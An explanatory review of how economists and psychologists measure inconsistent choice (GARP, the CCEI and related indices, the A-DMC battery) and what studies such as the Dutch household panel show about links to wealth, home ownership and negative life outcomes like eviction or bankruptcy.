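# Inconsistent choices and life outcomes: what the human evidence shows

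## What counts as an inconsistent choice and how it is scored

Economists call a person's choices consistent when one stable ranking of the options could account for all of them. Many people choose inconsistently. They pick one thing over another and later reverse themselves, answer differently when someone rewords the question, or buy an option when a better one was available for less. Researchers have measured such inconsistency in laboratory experiments, supermarket receipts and insurance records, and some have compared it with people's wealth, health and debts.

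If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can in principle charge them a small fee to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and repeat this until their money runs out. Theorists have long used this "money pump" to argue that inconsistency is costly. Whether inconsistency leaves real people worse off is an empirical question. Any study of it has to establish what the researchers measured, what losses came with inconsistency, and whether inconsistency caused them, since intelligence, schooling or a comfortable income could make people both more consistent and better off.

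"Inconsistent" can refer to several different failings, and the standard scores can differ widely for the same behaviour.

### Reading a preference from a purchase

Economists can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices. When a shopper takes home one basket but could have afforded another, economists can infer that the shopper liked the chosen basket at least as much. This inference, called revealed preference, rests on the assumption that people would rather have more than less. If the rejected basket was cheaper, the choice counts as evidence of a strict preference, because the shopper could have bought that basket and had money left for a little more of everything, as Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*.

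An example is a shopper who buys only tea and coffee. In week one, a packet of tea costs 1 euro and a packet of coffee costs 2 euros, and the shopper buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee for 10 euros. In week two, the prices are switched, and the shopper buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee, again for 10 euros. Each week, the shopper buys more of whichever good is more expensive.

In week one, the shopper paid 10 euros for the coffee-heavy basket when the tea-heavy one would have cost 8, which reveals a strict preference for the coffee-heavy basket. In week two the costs were reversed, and the shopper paid 10 euros for the tea-heavy basket. That reveals the opposite strict preference, so no fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

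The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out loops of this kind at any length. Suppose a chain of choices leads from basket x to basket y, and at each step the person chose one basket when the next was affordable. GARP then requires that the person never chose y at prices where x was strictly cheaper. Comparing purchases two at a time can miss a longer loop. Aguiar and colleagues give an example with three goods and three purchases. Each basket cost 22 when the person bought it. At those prices, the next basket in the loop would have cost 13 and the remaining one 25, which made it unaffordable. No two of these purchases are inconsistent with each other, but the three together form a loop.

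The absence of loops is the right test because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It concerns utility functions, which give every basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the person likes better. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, increasing in every good, gives each purchased basket at least as high a number as anything else the person could have afforded. No such function can exist if the purchases contain a loop, because a basket in the loop would need a number higher than its own. More surprisingly, if there are no loops, a suitable function always exists, and there is always one without jumps.

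The theorem also yields a check that a computer can run. The purchases pass if there are numbers U (the utility of each basket) and positive numbers λ (the worth of an extra euro at the time of each purchase) such that, for every pair of purchases t and s,

U(t) − U(s) ≥ λ(t) × (cost of basket t − cost of basket s, both at the prices of purchase t).

The tea and coffee shopper's choice in week one requires U(coffee-heavy) − U(tea-heavy) to be at least 2λ(1), and the choice in week two requires U(tea-heavy) − U(coffee-heavy) to be at least 2λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives zero on the left and a positive number on the right, so no values of U and positive λ satisfy both.

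People with very different tastes can all satisfy GARP. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had 168 Californian students each divide a budget among three accounts 50 times. The students knew that only one account, picked at random with equal odds, would pay out. One student split the tokens almost evenly every time, which guarantees almost the same pay whichever account is picked. Another put almost everything into the cheapest account, and a third spent about the same amount on each. All three were roughly consistent, despite their very different attitudes to risk.

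### Four scores for the same two purchases

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and nearly everyone who makes enough choices fails it, so researchers score how badly a person fails. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four most common indices. Here is each index for the tea and coffee shopper and for the loop of three purchases.

| Index | How researchers compute it | Tea and coffee | Three-purchase loop |
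|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) | Shrink all budgets by the same percentage until no violation remains; report the fraction left | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Money pump index | Add up the gaps around the loop; divide by spending | 20% | 41% |
| Minimum cost index | Find the cheapest set of revealed preferences whose removal breaks every loop; divide its cost by total spending | 10% | 14% |
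| Houtman-Maks index | Find the largest share of choices that satisfies GARP | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A perfectly consistent person scores 1 on the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index and 0 on the other two. If the shopper's budget is cut from 10 euros to 8, the rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. It is then no longer strictly cheaper, so the violation disappears, and the CCEI is 8 divided by 10, or 0.80. The rejected basket is 2 euros cheaper than the chosen one each week, so the money pump takes 4 euros out of 20. Removing either of the two revealed preferences breaks the loop, at a cost of 2 euros out of 20. Either purchase is consistent on its own, so the Houtman-Maks index is one out of two.

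The same pair of shopping trips can be scored as 20 percent or 10 percent wasteful, depending on how the index counts the error. Suppose the shopper has a fixed ranking of the two baskets. If the tea-heavy basket ranks higher, the mistake was in week one, when the shopper spent 10 euros on the coffee-heavy basket although the better one cost 8. If the coffee-heavy basket ranks higher, the mistake was in week two. Either way, a single error of 2 euros explains both choices. The CCEI divides that error by the 10 euros spent in the bad week, which gives 20 percent, and the minimum cost index divides it by the 20 euros spent in both weeks, which gives 10 percent. The money pump index counts a 2-euro loss in each week, or 4 of the 20 euros, which also gives 20 percent.

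In a money pump, a trader who knows the shopper's habits buys the tea-heavy basket in week one and the coffee-heavy basket in week two for 8 euros each, and sells each to the shopper for 10. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) uses the same example at half the quantities and shows that a pump can exist without any violation of GARP. Someone might buy one unit of each of two festive foods when the price is 1, and two units of each in the holiday season when the price is 2. They could have saved money by buying the larger basket when prices were low and the smaller one when prices were high. A trader could exploit this, losing 2 in one round and gaining 4 in the other. But eating more at a feast is reasonable, and it doesn't violate GARP, which fails only when the trader can profit in every round, as with the tea and coffee.

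The indices can differ much more for longer loops. The CCEI depends only on a loop's weakest link, because shrinking the budgets enough to break that link breaks the whole loop, however large the other gaps are. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a loop of three purchases in which two of the links are exact ties. The slightest shrinking of the budgets breaks this loop, so the CCEI is 1, the same as for perfectly consistent choices. But the remaining gap can be so large that the money pump index is close to 100 percent of spending.

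The number of violations also matters, but the CCEI doesn't always reflect it. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten and Bob switches every period, yet both have a CCEI of 0.80. The Houtman-Maks index distinguishes them because nine tenths of Alice's choices are consistent with each other and only half of Bob's are, but it doesn't measure how much money was at stake in each violation. Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, designed the minimum cost index to reflect both the number of violations and their severity.

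### Why a score is not money lost

Many papers describe a CCEI of 0.80 as a person "wasting" 20 percent of their income. Echenique objects that spending is wasteful only relative to a goal the person could have reached for less, and it is unclear what that goal would be when no utility function fits their choices. Echenique considers one possible goal, owning the same baskets, using two purchases that cost 1 each and have a CCEI of 0.80. Buying both baskets at the second set of prices would save 10 percent rather than 20, and buying each basket at the other's prices would save 35 percent.

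Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index and see no difficulty in interpreting it, provided the wording is exact. A CCEI of 0.90 means that under some utility function, the person never overspent by materially more than 10 percent on any purchase. It also means that under any utility function, there is at least one purchase where the person could have done just as well for about 10 percent less. The index therefore describes the worst purchase under the most charitable reading of the person's tastes, not the average loss, and most of the purchases may have been faultless. Echenique recommends an earlier version of this wording to other researchers, so the dispute is mostly over looser talk of wasted income, and the objection to that looks right.

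The score does not measure how much a person loses in real life. The trader in the money pump is, as Echenique and colleagues put it, "a fictional character", and supermarkets do not profit from inconsistent customers by reversing their purchases. The sums in experiments are also small. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports a large experiment on a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 choices and was paid for one of them, drawn at random, at 25 cents a point. No choice could pay more than 100 points, or 25 euros, so a person who threw away a fifth of that lost at most 5 euros. If low scorers turn out to be thousands of euros poorer, the experiment did not cause the difference. Their scores would have to reflect how they choose elsewhere, or something else about them.

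Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that the correlation between rationality and traits such as education or income can change sign depending on whether scores are expressed as a percentage of spending or in dollars. A rich household that misspends 3 percent of a large budget can lose more dollars than a poor one that misspends 5 percent of a small budget. The problem was milder in experimental data.

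### Four things that are easy to confuse

Violating GARP, violating expected utility theory, choosing a dominated option and having a bad outcome are four different things, and some can happen without the others.

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person attaches a utility to each possible payoff, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. This theory demands much more than GARP does. One of its requirements is independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome should not change which of the two a person prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that sensible people break this rule, and experimental subjects often do. They may choose a sure sum over a risky larger one, then favour the larger one once both are unlikely. Such a person can still have a stable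 ranking of gambles. One student in the experiment by Dembo and colleagues tended to hold equal amounts in two of the three accounts over a wide range of prices, a pattern that breaks expected utility theory but fits a well-known alternative to it.

When payoffs depend on chance, one option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. It is hard to think of a reason to take the dominated option, whatever a person's attitude to risk, but the choices of someone who takes it can still satisfy GARP.

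Choices can be perfectly consistent even when some of them are dominated. The clearest case is a person who always puts everything into the same account. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two accounts, A and B, pays out, and the person always chooses A. When a point in A costs twice as much as a point in B, the person has a 50% chance of getting 50 points, but could have had the same chance of getting 100 points by choosing B. The person makes a dominated choice like this whenever A is more expensive. Yet the choices all maximize the utility function "number of points in A", so the CCEI is exactly 1. Of the 1,182 people in the Dutch experiment, 29 behaved almost exactly like this.

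To detect such people, Choi and colleagues add to each person's record a copy with the accounts swapped, then score the combined set. The accounts are equally likely to pay, so someone who chooses 50 points in A at one set of prices should choose 50 points in B when the prices are swapped. For the person above, that one choice and its swapped copy already give a CCEI of 0.50. Across the whole Dutch sample, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733 when the swapped copies were included.

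In the tea and coffee example, whether each purchase is dominated by itself depends on what the goods are. If they are groceries, neither basket is dominated, because each contains more of something, and only the two purchases together are inconsistent. If the goods are instead points in accounts A and B, buying 2 and 4 at prices 1 and 2 costs 10 euros and gives even odds of 2 or 4 points. The reverse allocation gives the same odds for 8 euros. Each purchase is then a dominated choice by itself. With equal odds, buying fewer points in the cheaper account is always dominated. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, derives the exact conditions for choices from a budget line in general.

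Dembo and colleagues put the three standards on one scale by computing a CCEI for each. With a cut-off of 0.95, 63 percent of their students came close enough to maximizing some utility function, 28 percent to maximizing one that respects dominance, and 16 percent to maximizing expected utility. On average, loops and dominance violations together lowered the score by 12.5 points out of 100, and the further requirements of expected utility lowered it by only 2.3 more. So most of these students' departure from expected utility came from violating requirements more basic than the independence axiom. By contrast, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that when people did not know the odds, most satisfied GARP but the vast majority violated the version of expected utility theory in which people form their own probabilities. Someone reported to "violate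 expected utility" therefore may or may not have made choices that contain a loop. Psychologists' test batteries for decision-making competence also cover other failings, such as changing an answer when only the wording of the question has changed.

These measures don't show how well a person does. The student who put nearly everything into the cheapest of three accounts was consistent and chose almost no dominated options, but had a two-in-three chance of getting little or nothing from the draw. The person who always picks A will sometimes be lucky, because when A comes up they get 50 points and B would have given them zero. GARP also permits any stable aim, including a ruinous one, so someone who spends every spare euro on gambling every week, whatever the prices, can have a perfect score.

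### When a test can catch anyone

A high score means little if almost anyone would have earned it. Suppose prices never change and a shopper's budget rises from 10 euros to 20. Whatever the shopper buys with the full 20 euros was unaffordable with 10, so the choices can show that the second purchase is preferred to the first, but not the reverse. No loop can arise, even if the shopper chooses at random. Household spending data are often similar, because incomes and total spending change a lot while relative prices change little. Echenique and colleagues treat it as a real concern that most earlier studies found few violations.

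A test has power, meaning a good chance of exposing inconsistent choices, only if there are enough budgets and they cross, so that each allows some baskets that the other does not. The tea and coffee budgets cross, but two purchases are too few for a powerful test. A shopper who picked a random point on each week's budget line would have a one in three chance each week of choosing a basket that was also affordable in the other week. A violation requires this to happen in both weeks, so the test would detect one only one time in nine. With 25 choices there are 300 pairs to compare, and with 50 choices there are 1,225, not counting longer loops.

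The usual benchmark is simulated random choice, which Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. Researchers simulate people who pick any affordable point with equal probability, then compare their scores with those of human participants. A CCEI of 0.90 is well above the random average in a task where random choosers average 0.60, but below it where they average 0.95. The benchmark also helps show whether low scores reflect anything more than error, though random choice is a crude model of a person who is trying but makes mistakes.

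A test's power depends on the theory being tested as well as on the budgets. Dembo and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers who picked at random but never violated dominance, and scored them against expected utility theory. Just over 20 percent scored above 0.90 when there were three accounts, compared with more than 80 percent when there were only two. An experiment with two accounts can therefore be a demanding test of GARP and still give most people who don't maximize expected utility a score that suggests they do.

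## Choice consistency and household wealth in the Dutch panel

The experiment on the Dutch household panel was a demanding test of consistency. When Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random from similar budgets, every one of them violated GARP. Their CCEI averaged 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the human participants. The panel also had an advantage over a laboratory sample of students because its members report their assets and debts every year, so the researchers could check whether people with higher CCEI scores were richer.

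In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account, which were equally likely to pay out, by clicking on a straight line on a graph. On a line running from 100 blue points to 50 red points, for example, each extra red point meant giving up two blue points. The computer drew new lines at random for each person, with at least one end at 50 points or more and neither end above 100. Participants didn't learn their winnings until after the last round, so they couldn't react to luck in earlier rounds.

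This panel, the CentERpanel, covers more than 2,000 households and represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Of the adults invited, 1,182 finished the experiment, 190 logged in but quit, and 968 never logged in. Nearly half of those who quit were 65 or older, compared with a fifth of those who finished. Choi and colleagues corrected statistically for differences in who took part, using how regularly each person had answered earlier surveys, and the differences between groups barely changed. The correction assumes that regular survey-takers are no more consistent than otherwise similar people. That is open to doubt, because a careful person might both answer surveys regularly and choose consistently.

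### Who scored higher

About 23 percent of the participants had no violations, while one in ten scored below 0.68. Participants who were richer, better educated, male or younger scored higher on average. The last column shows, in hundredths of a CCEI point, the gap that remains when a regression holds the other traits constant.

| Comparison | Mean CCEI | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
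| Monthly household income of 5,000 euros or more, against under 2,500 | 0.901 and 0.856 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| High education, against low | 0.899 and 0.863 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Men, against women | 0.887 and 0.874 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Under 35, against 65 and over | 0.920 and 0.843 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

Together, the traits in the regression account for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The scores of two people of the same age, sex, schooling and income often differ by far more than the averages of these groups do.

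Some of the gaps also depend on which consistency score is used. When Choi and colleagues used the stricter score that also penalizes dominated choices, the adjusted education gap grew to 6.0 and the age gap to 8.1. The income gap shrank to 1.7 and the gap between men and women to 1.1, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers call the two sets of results qualitatively similar, which is fair for age and education but overstates the similarity for income and sex.

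### The wealth regression

Each household in the panel names the member most involved in its finances, and Choi and colleagues compared that person's score with the household's wealth. They defined wealth as what the members owned minus what they owed, averaged over 2008 and 2009. It includes homes, savings, shares and businesses but not pensions. They had both a score and wealth data for 703 households. Average wealth was about 164,000 euros and the median was 93,000. A quarter of the households had less than 11,000 euros, and a tenth had more than 520,000.

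The main analysis uses 517 of these households. Of the 186 that the researchers left out, 54 had negative or missing income, 74 had negative wealth, and 49 had a financial decision-maker under 35, an age at which borrowing often makes sense. Seven more were extreme outliers, and two lacked data on education. The researchers dropped the households with negative wealth because the regression uses the logarithm of wealth, which is undefined for negative numbers. Excluding them limits the analysis, since households that owe more than they own are an obvious place to look for harm from bad decisions.

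The fitted equation is

log(wealth) = 1.35 × CCEI + 0.58 × log(income) + terms for age, sex, partner, children, education and occupation.

Because the regression uses the logarithm of wealth, the coefficient on the CCEI reflects how much wealthier, in percentage terms, a household tends to be than a similar one with a lower score. Its p-value is 0.017, so if there were no link, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up in about 1.7 percent of samples.

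A full point of CCEI is an unrealistically large difference, so Choi and colleagues express the result per standard deviation, a common measure of how much people vary. From their published figures, the standard deviation among these respondents works out to about 0.133. Multiplying that by 1.35 gives 0.18, which they report as 18 percent more wealth. Strictly, a difference of 0.18 in log wealth is 20 percent, because e^0.18 is about 1.20. Including the households with younger decision-makers lowers the reported figure to 15 percent. In the abstract of the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, they give a range of 15 to 19 percent.

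That range comes from different versions of the regression and understates the uncertainty in each. The coefficient of 1.35 has a standard error of 0.566, which gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.46. This corresponds to 3 to 39 percent more wealth per standard deviation of CCEI. At the median household wealth of 93,000 euros, the central estimate is about 18,000 euros, with an interval of 3,000 to 36,000.

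A study this imprecise is also likely to overstate a modest link if it finds one. Only a coefficient of about 1.11 or more, roughly 16 percent per standard deviation, would have passed the usual 5 percent test. If the true figure were 8 percent, most studies of this size would miss it, and those that found it would estimate it at about 16 percent or more.

The result is weaker in euros than in logarithms. Choi and colleagues also ran a regression on wealth itself, which can include households in debt, using 568 households. The estimate was about 102,000 euros for a full point of CCEI, or about 13,600 euros per standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.054. The confidence interval for one standard deviation runs from just below zero to about 27,000 euros. The average household had about 164,000 euros, so a standard deviation of CCEI goes with a difference of 8 percent of average wealth, less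 than half the percentage from the logarithmic regression. The logarithmic regression counts the step from 500 to 1,000 euros as much as the step from 250,000 to 500,000, while a few very rich households can largely determine the estimate in euros.

The result also depends on the index used. With the Houtman-Maks index, which counts the choices in the largest consistent set, each extra consistent choice out of 25 is associated with about 7 percent more wealth, significant at the 5 percent level. With a stricter variant of the CCEI proposed by the economist Hal Varian, the association is significant only at the 10 percent level. Neither association is significant when wealth is measured in euros. Together, these results make a positive association likely but leave its size very uncertain.

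### What adding controls can show

Consistent people might be richer for reasons that have nothing to do with how they choose. They might have earned more in the past, be more patient, or expect to live longer and so save more. Researchers can't measure every such factor, so Choi and colleagues followed an approach associated with the economists Altonji, Elder and Taber. They added measures that should overlap with the missing factors and checked whether the coefficient on the CCEI changed. If high scorers are richer because they earned more in the past, the coefficient should drop once the regression includes past income. If it doesn't change, a missing factor would have to be quite unlike the measured ones to explain the link.

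| Added to the regression | Households | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income in 2004 and 2006 | 449 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Education | 517 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Risk-taking in the experiment | 517 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Survey answers about investment risk | 517 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 517 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Expected chance of living to 80 | 414 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
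| CCEI that also penalizes dominated choices | 517 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| "Trembling" in another experiment | 326 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| Three-question reasoning test | 517 | 1.35 | 1.18 |

The coefficient changes little in most rows. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions, and that this ability affects wealth.

Several of these controls could hardly have changed the coefficient, so the table is less reassuring than it looks. A control can change the coefficient only if it is related to both wealth and the consistency score. Attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan barely predicted wealth in this sample, and the regressions explain about the same share of its variation with or without them. Patience or caution may still matter for wealth, because a rough measure of an important trait can leave a coefficient unchanged.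 The conscientiousness score, for example, comes from people rating themselves on ten statements, such as whether they do chores right away.

Past income was a better test because it did help to predict wealth, and adding it lowered the coefficient by only 2 percent. But the records went back only to 2004, and many of these households had been earning for decades. Restricting the analysis to the 449 households with past income data also changed the coefficient far more than the control did, raising it from 1.35 to 1.93 before past income was added.

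Controlling for the reasoning test lowered the coefficient on consistency the most, by 13 percent. The test consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and each correct answer was associated with about 12 percent more wealth. Many respondents had never taken the test, so the researchers assigned them the average score. Even for those who took it, three questions are a limited measure of intelligence, so a fuller test might have lowered the coefficient further.

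The stricter score, which penalizes dominated choices as well as loops, added almost nothing once the ordinary CCEI was in the regression. Choi and colleagues suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability. Their appendix gives a reason for caution, because with Varian's index the stricter version has the larger coefficient, though neither is significant. The ordinary and stricter CCEI are also closely related (correlation 0.645), and a sample of 517 households is too small to tell whether loops or dominated choices matter more for wealth.

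The "trembling" measure comes from a separate experiment on the same panel, which the economists von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström published in 2011. Participants chose between gambles in price lists, tables whose terms change from row to row. The researchers fitted a model of preferences to each person's answers and estimated how often that person chose at random instead of following those preferences. Among the 326 households with both measures, one standard deviation less trembling was associated with 17 percent more wealth (p = 0.057). The CCEI coefficient fell from 1.40 to 1.27 (p = 0.083).

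A second experiment, with a different task and a different scoring method, also suggests that people who choose erratically have less wealth. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. However, trembling and the CCEI are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.178 in absolute value, which doesn't fit well with the idea of one general ability. Either the two experiments measure different things or at least one of the scores is noisy. Chen and colleagues later gave a similar task to Chinese shoppers and found no correlation between the shoppers' scores and the consistency of their supermarket purchases.

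Adding controls cannot establish the direction of causation. Wealth might make people more consistent, because someone with savings and property gets practice at comparing prices and risks, and may be calmer in an experiment about money than someone who is behind on the rent. Choi and colleagues had only one consistency score per person, and they didn't change anyone's wealth or way of choosing. Their regression would look much the same if consistency produced wealth, wealth produced consistency, or a good start in life produced both.

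### Home ownership

Choi and colleagues also examined what the households owned. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, in a sample where about 69 percent did, and their households held 4.3 percentage points more of their wealth in housing. There was weaker evidence that high scorers kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts. They were also somewhat more likely to own shares, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

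Dutch tax rules favoured home ownership. Owners could deduct mortgage interest in full, and their homes were exempt from the usual tax on capital. For other assets, the tax office treated 4 percent of the value as income and taxed that at 30 percent, an annual tax of 1.2 percent of the value. Choi and colleagues argue that buying a home with a mortgage was therefore often a good financial decision, and that people with better judgment would be more likely to make it.

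This is their most concrete explanation of how consistent choices could lead to greater wealth. It is plausible, but a household that already has money can more easily afford a deposit and get a mortgage, so home ownership could be a result of wealth as well as a cause.

### Other standards and other populations

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalysed the Dutch choices by measuring how close each person came to a more demanding standard, maximizing expected utility while disliking risk. Someone who meets this standard puts relatively less into an account as it becomes more expensive. The measure is the smallest change in prices that would make all of a person's choices fit the standard, with 0 for a perfect fit. The Dutch median was 2.73, which means the relative price of the two accounts would have to change by a factor of up to 3.73.

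This measure ranks people very differently from the CCEI. The correlation between the two in the Dutch data had a magnitude of only 0.18, and people with a perfect CCEI varied on the new measure about as much as everyone else. Younger, better-educated and employed participants came closer to expected utility. There was no detectable difference between men and women or between high- and low-income households. Echenique and colleagues compared the measure with income but not with wealth, so their paper does not test the main Dutch result.

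They also calculated a score that Polisson, Quah and Renou proposed in 2020. It is a version of the CCEI for expected utility that doesn't assume people dislike risk. The two expected-utility measures agreed in general, but their results differed for many individuals. Some people were close to expected utility on one measure and far from it on the other.

Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023), in *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, used the same kind of test to compare elite students in the United States and Africa. Most students in both groups made choices that some utility function could broadly explain, but the American scores were "substantially higher". This gap was much smaller than the one on a standard test of cognitive ability. Students could earn money from their choices about risk but not from correct answers on the cognitive test, so differences in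 effort may explain part of the contrast.

An earlier working paper on the same question, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), compared American students with students at the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania. It reported "very small or no significant differences" in consistency but a much larger gap in cognitive test scores. Because the main finding changed this much between versions, the size of the consistency gap is uncertain. Either way, comparing students in a rich country and a poor one can't show whether consistent individuals later become richer.

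No known study has directly replicated the wealth result by giving the same task to a new sample and repeating the regression, although the means to do so exist. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) put their data and code in a public archive, and Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less*, used the same software to measure choice consistency in another survey. Echenique and colleagues also analysed two American surveys that included the task, with 1,119 and 1,423 participants. Higher-income households came significantly closer to expected utility in the larger survey but not in the smaller one. Because those comparisons used income instead of wealth and a different measure of rationality from the CCEI, the evidence linking the CCEI to wealth still comes only from the one Dutch sample.

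## Decision-making competence, framing and life events

Psychologists have studied the link between choice and life outcomes with questionnaires instead of budget lines. In 2007, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published a battery of tasks called Adult Decision-Making Competence (A-DMC), together with a checklist of harms that may not show up in a household's net wealth, such as eviction or a night in jail.

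### The six tasks

In the framing task, people rate the same choice twice, worded differently each time, with other tasks in between. UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, an online guide to the battery, gives an example about a pesticide that threatens 1,200 endangered animals. Option A saves 600 of them for sure. Option B has a 75 percent chance of saving 800 and a 25 percent chance of saving none. People answer on a scale from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B). The loss version describes the same options by how many animals die. Under A, 600 die for sure, and under B there is a 75 percent chance that 400 die and a 25 percent chance that all 1,200 do. A person shows a framing effect if their two ratings differ. Seven of the fourteen pairs of questions are risky choices like this one. The other seven describe a single feature in good or bad terms, such as ground beef that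 is 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat.

The sunk-cost task tests whether people can ignore money they can't get back. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) gives the example of someone buying a 200-dollar ring in instalments. The buyer has paid 100 dollars and owes another 100 when a shop across the street offers the same ring for 90. Staying with the first shop is a dominated choice because it costs 10 dollars more for an identical ring.

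Consistency in risk perception is measured by comparing probability estimates that people give in different parts of the questionnaire. For example, they estimate how likely they are to have a car accident while driving in the next year, and elsewhere how likely their driving is to be accident-free during that year. The two answers count as consistent if they add up to 100 percent, even if the person is far too optimistic.

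The table shows all six tasks. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects stable differences between people instead of measurement error. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports these reliability estimates for the 2007 sample, based on how well the items within each task agree.

| Task | What earns a high score | Standard of comparison | Reliability |
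|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Rating two descriptions of one choice alike | The person's own answers | 0.62 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together | The person's own answers | 0.72 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring what is already spent | A rule of good choice | 0.54 |
| Applying decision rules | Finding the DVD player that a stated rule picks out | A correct answer | 0.73 |
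| Under/overconfidence | Knowing how many of 34 true-or-false answers are right | The facts | 0.77 |
| Recognizing social norms | Guessing how many peers think 16 kinds of bad behaviour are sometimes OK | The peers' answers | 0.64 |

Only the first two tasks measure coherence, and only the framing task measures it in choices, because the risk task is about beliefs. The overall score therefore mostly measures things other than inconsistent choice. The researchers had also tried a task on path independence, an axiom under which it shouldn't matter whether a gamble comes in one stage or two. They dropped the task because it was neither reliable nor valid.

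The six abilities are also only loosely related. Among the adults in the 2018 paper, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.15. When Parker and colleagues fitted a model with one underlying ability, applying decision rules was by far the most closely tied to it, with a loading of 0.84, compared with 0.40 for framing. A typical item in the decision rules task lists five DVD players with ratings for picture, sound and so on, and the person must find the one with the highest average, which is closer to a reasoning test than to a choice between things one wants.

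### Counting what went wrong

The checklist, called the Decision Outcome Inventory, lists 41 bad outcomes that people may have had in the past ten years, from blisters after sunburn to bankruptcy. For 35 of them, people first answer whether they could have had the problem at all. Someone who hasn't flown can't have missed a flight, so that item doesn't count for or against them.

In the original scoring, rarer outcomes count for more because they are assumed to be worse. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, describe the weight as the share of people who could have had the problem but didn't. With the frequencies in the 2007 sample, the weight is about 0.91 for bankruptcy and 0.74 for sunburn blisters, so bankruptcy counts only about a quarter more. However, weighted scores and simple percentages correlate at 0.92, so the weights matter little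 for ranking people.

The 360 participants in the 2007 study came from social-service and other community organisations in Pittsburgh. They were 18 to 88 years old, and 74 percent were women. People who did better on the battery tended to report better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.29, according to UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)*. The two scores therefore share about 8 percent of their variation (0.29 squared). If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on the battery has about a 59 percent chance of being in the better half for outcomes, compared with 41 percent for a person in the bottom half.

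Intelligence, at least as measured here, explains little of the link between battery scores and outcomes. Battery scores correlated strongly (0.61) with scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, but Raven's scores barely predicted the outcomes (0.13). Holding Raven's scores constant would lower the correlation between battery scores and outcomes only from 0.29 to about 0.27. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that a link remained when the 2007 analysis controlled for Raven's scores, reading comprehension, socioeconomic status and demographics together.

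Socioeconomic status explains much more. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, analyzed the same 360 people using the simple percentage of bad outcomes. The standardized coefficient on the battery score was −0.26 alone and −0.15 after controlling for age and socioeconomic status, with nearly all of the drop due to socioeconomic status. The part of the battery score independent of both controls accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in outcomes.

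Even that may be an overestimate. The researchers had no income data, so they classified people's socioeconomic status by the organisation that had recruited them. People from the same organisation can differ a lot in income and family support, and the coefficient of −0.15 may still partly reflect those differences.

### Evictions, bankruptcies and divorces

The table shows the same 2015 paper's results for each outcome. The first two columns compare people who scored below and above the median on the battery. The odds ratios show how the odds of an outcome change when the battery score rises by one standard deviation, so 0.50 means the odds halve.

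| Outcome | Low scorers | High scorers | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evicted before the lease ran out | 23.6% | 3.4% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Mortgage or loan foreclosed | 12.9% | 2.9% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Quit a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Utilities cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Divorced | 26.2% | 9.3% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed with type 2 diabetes | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
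| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
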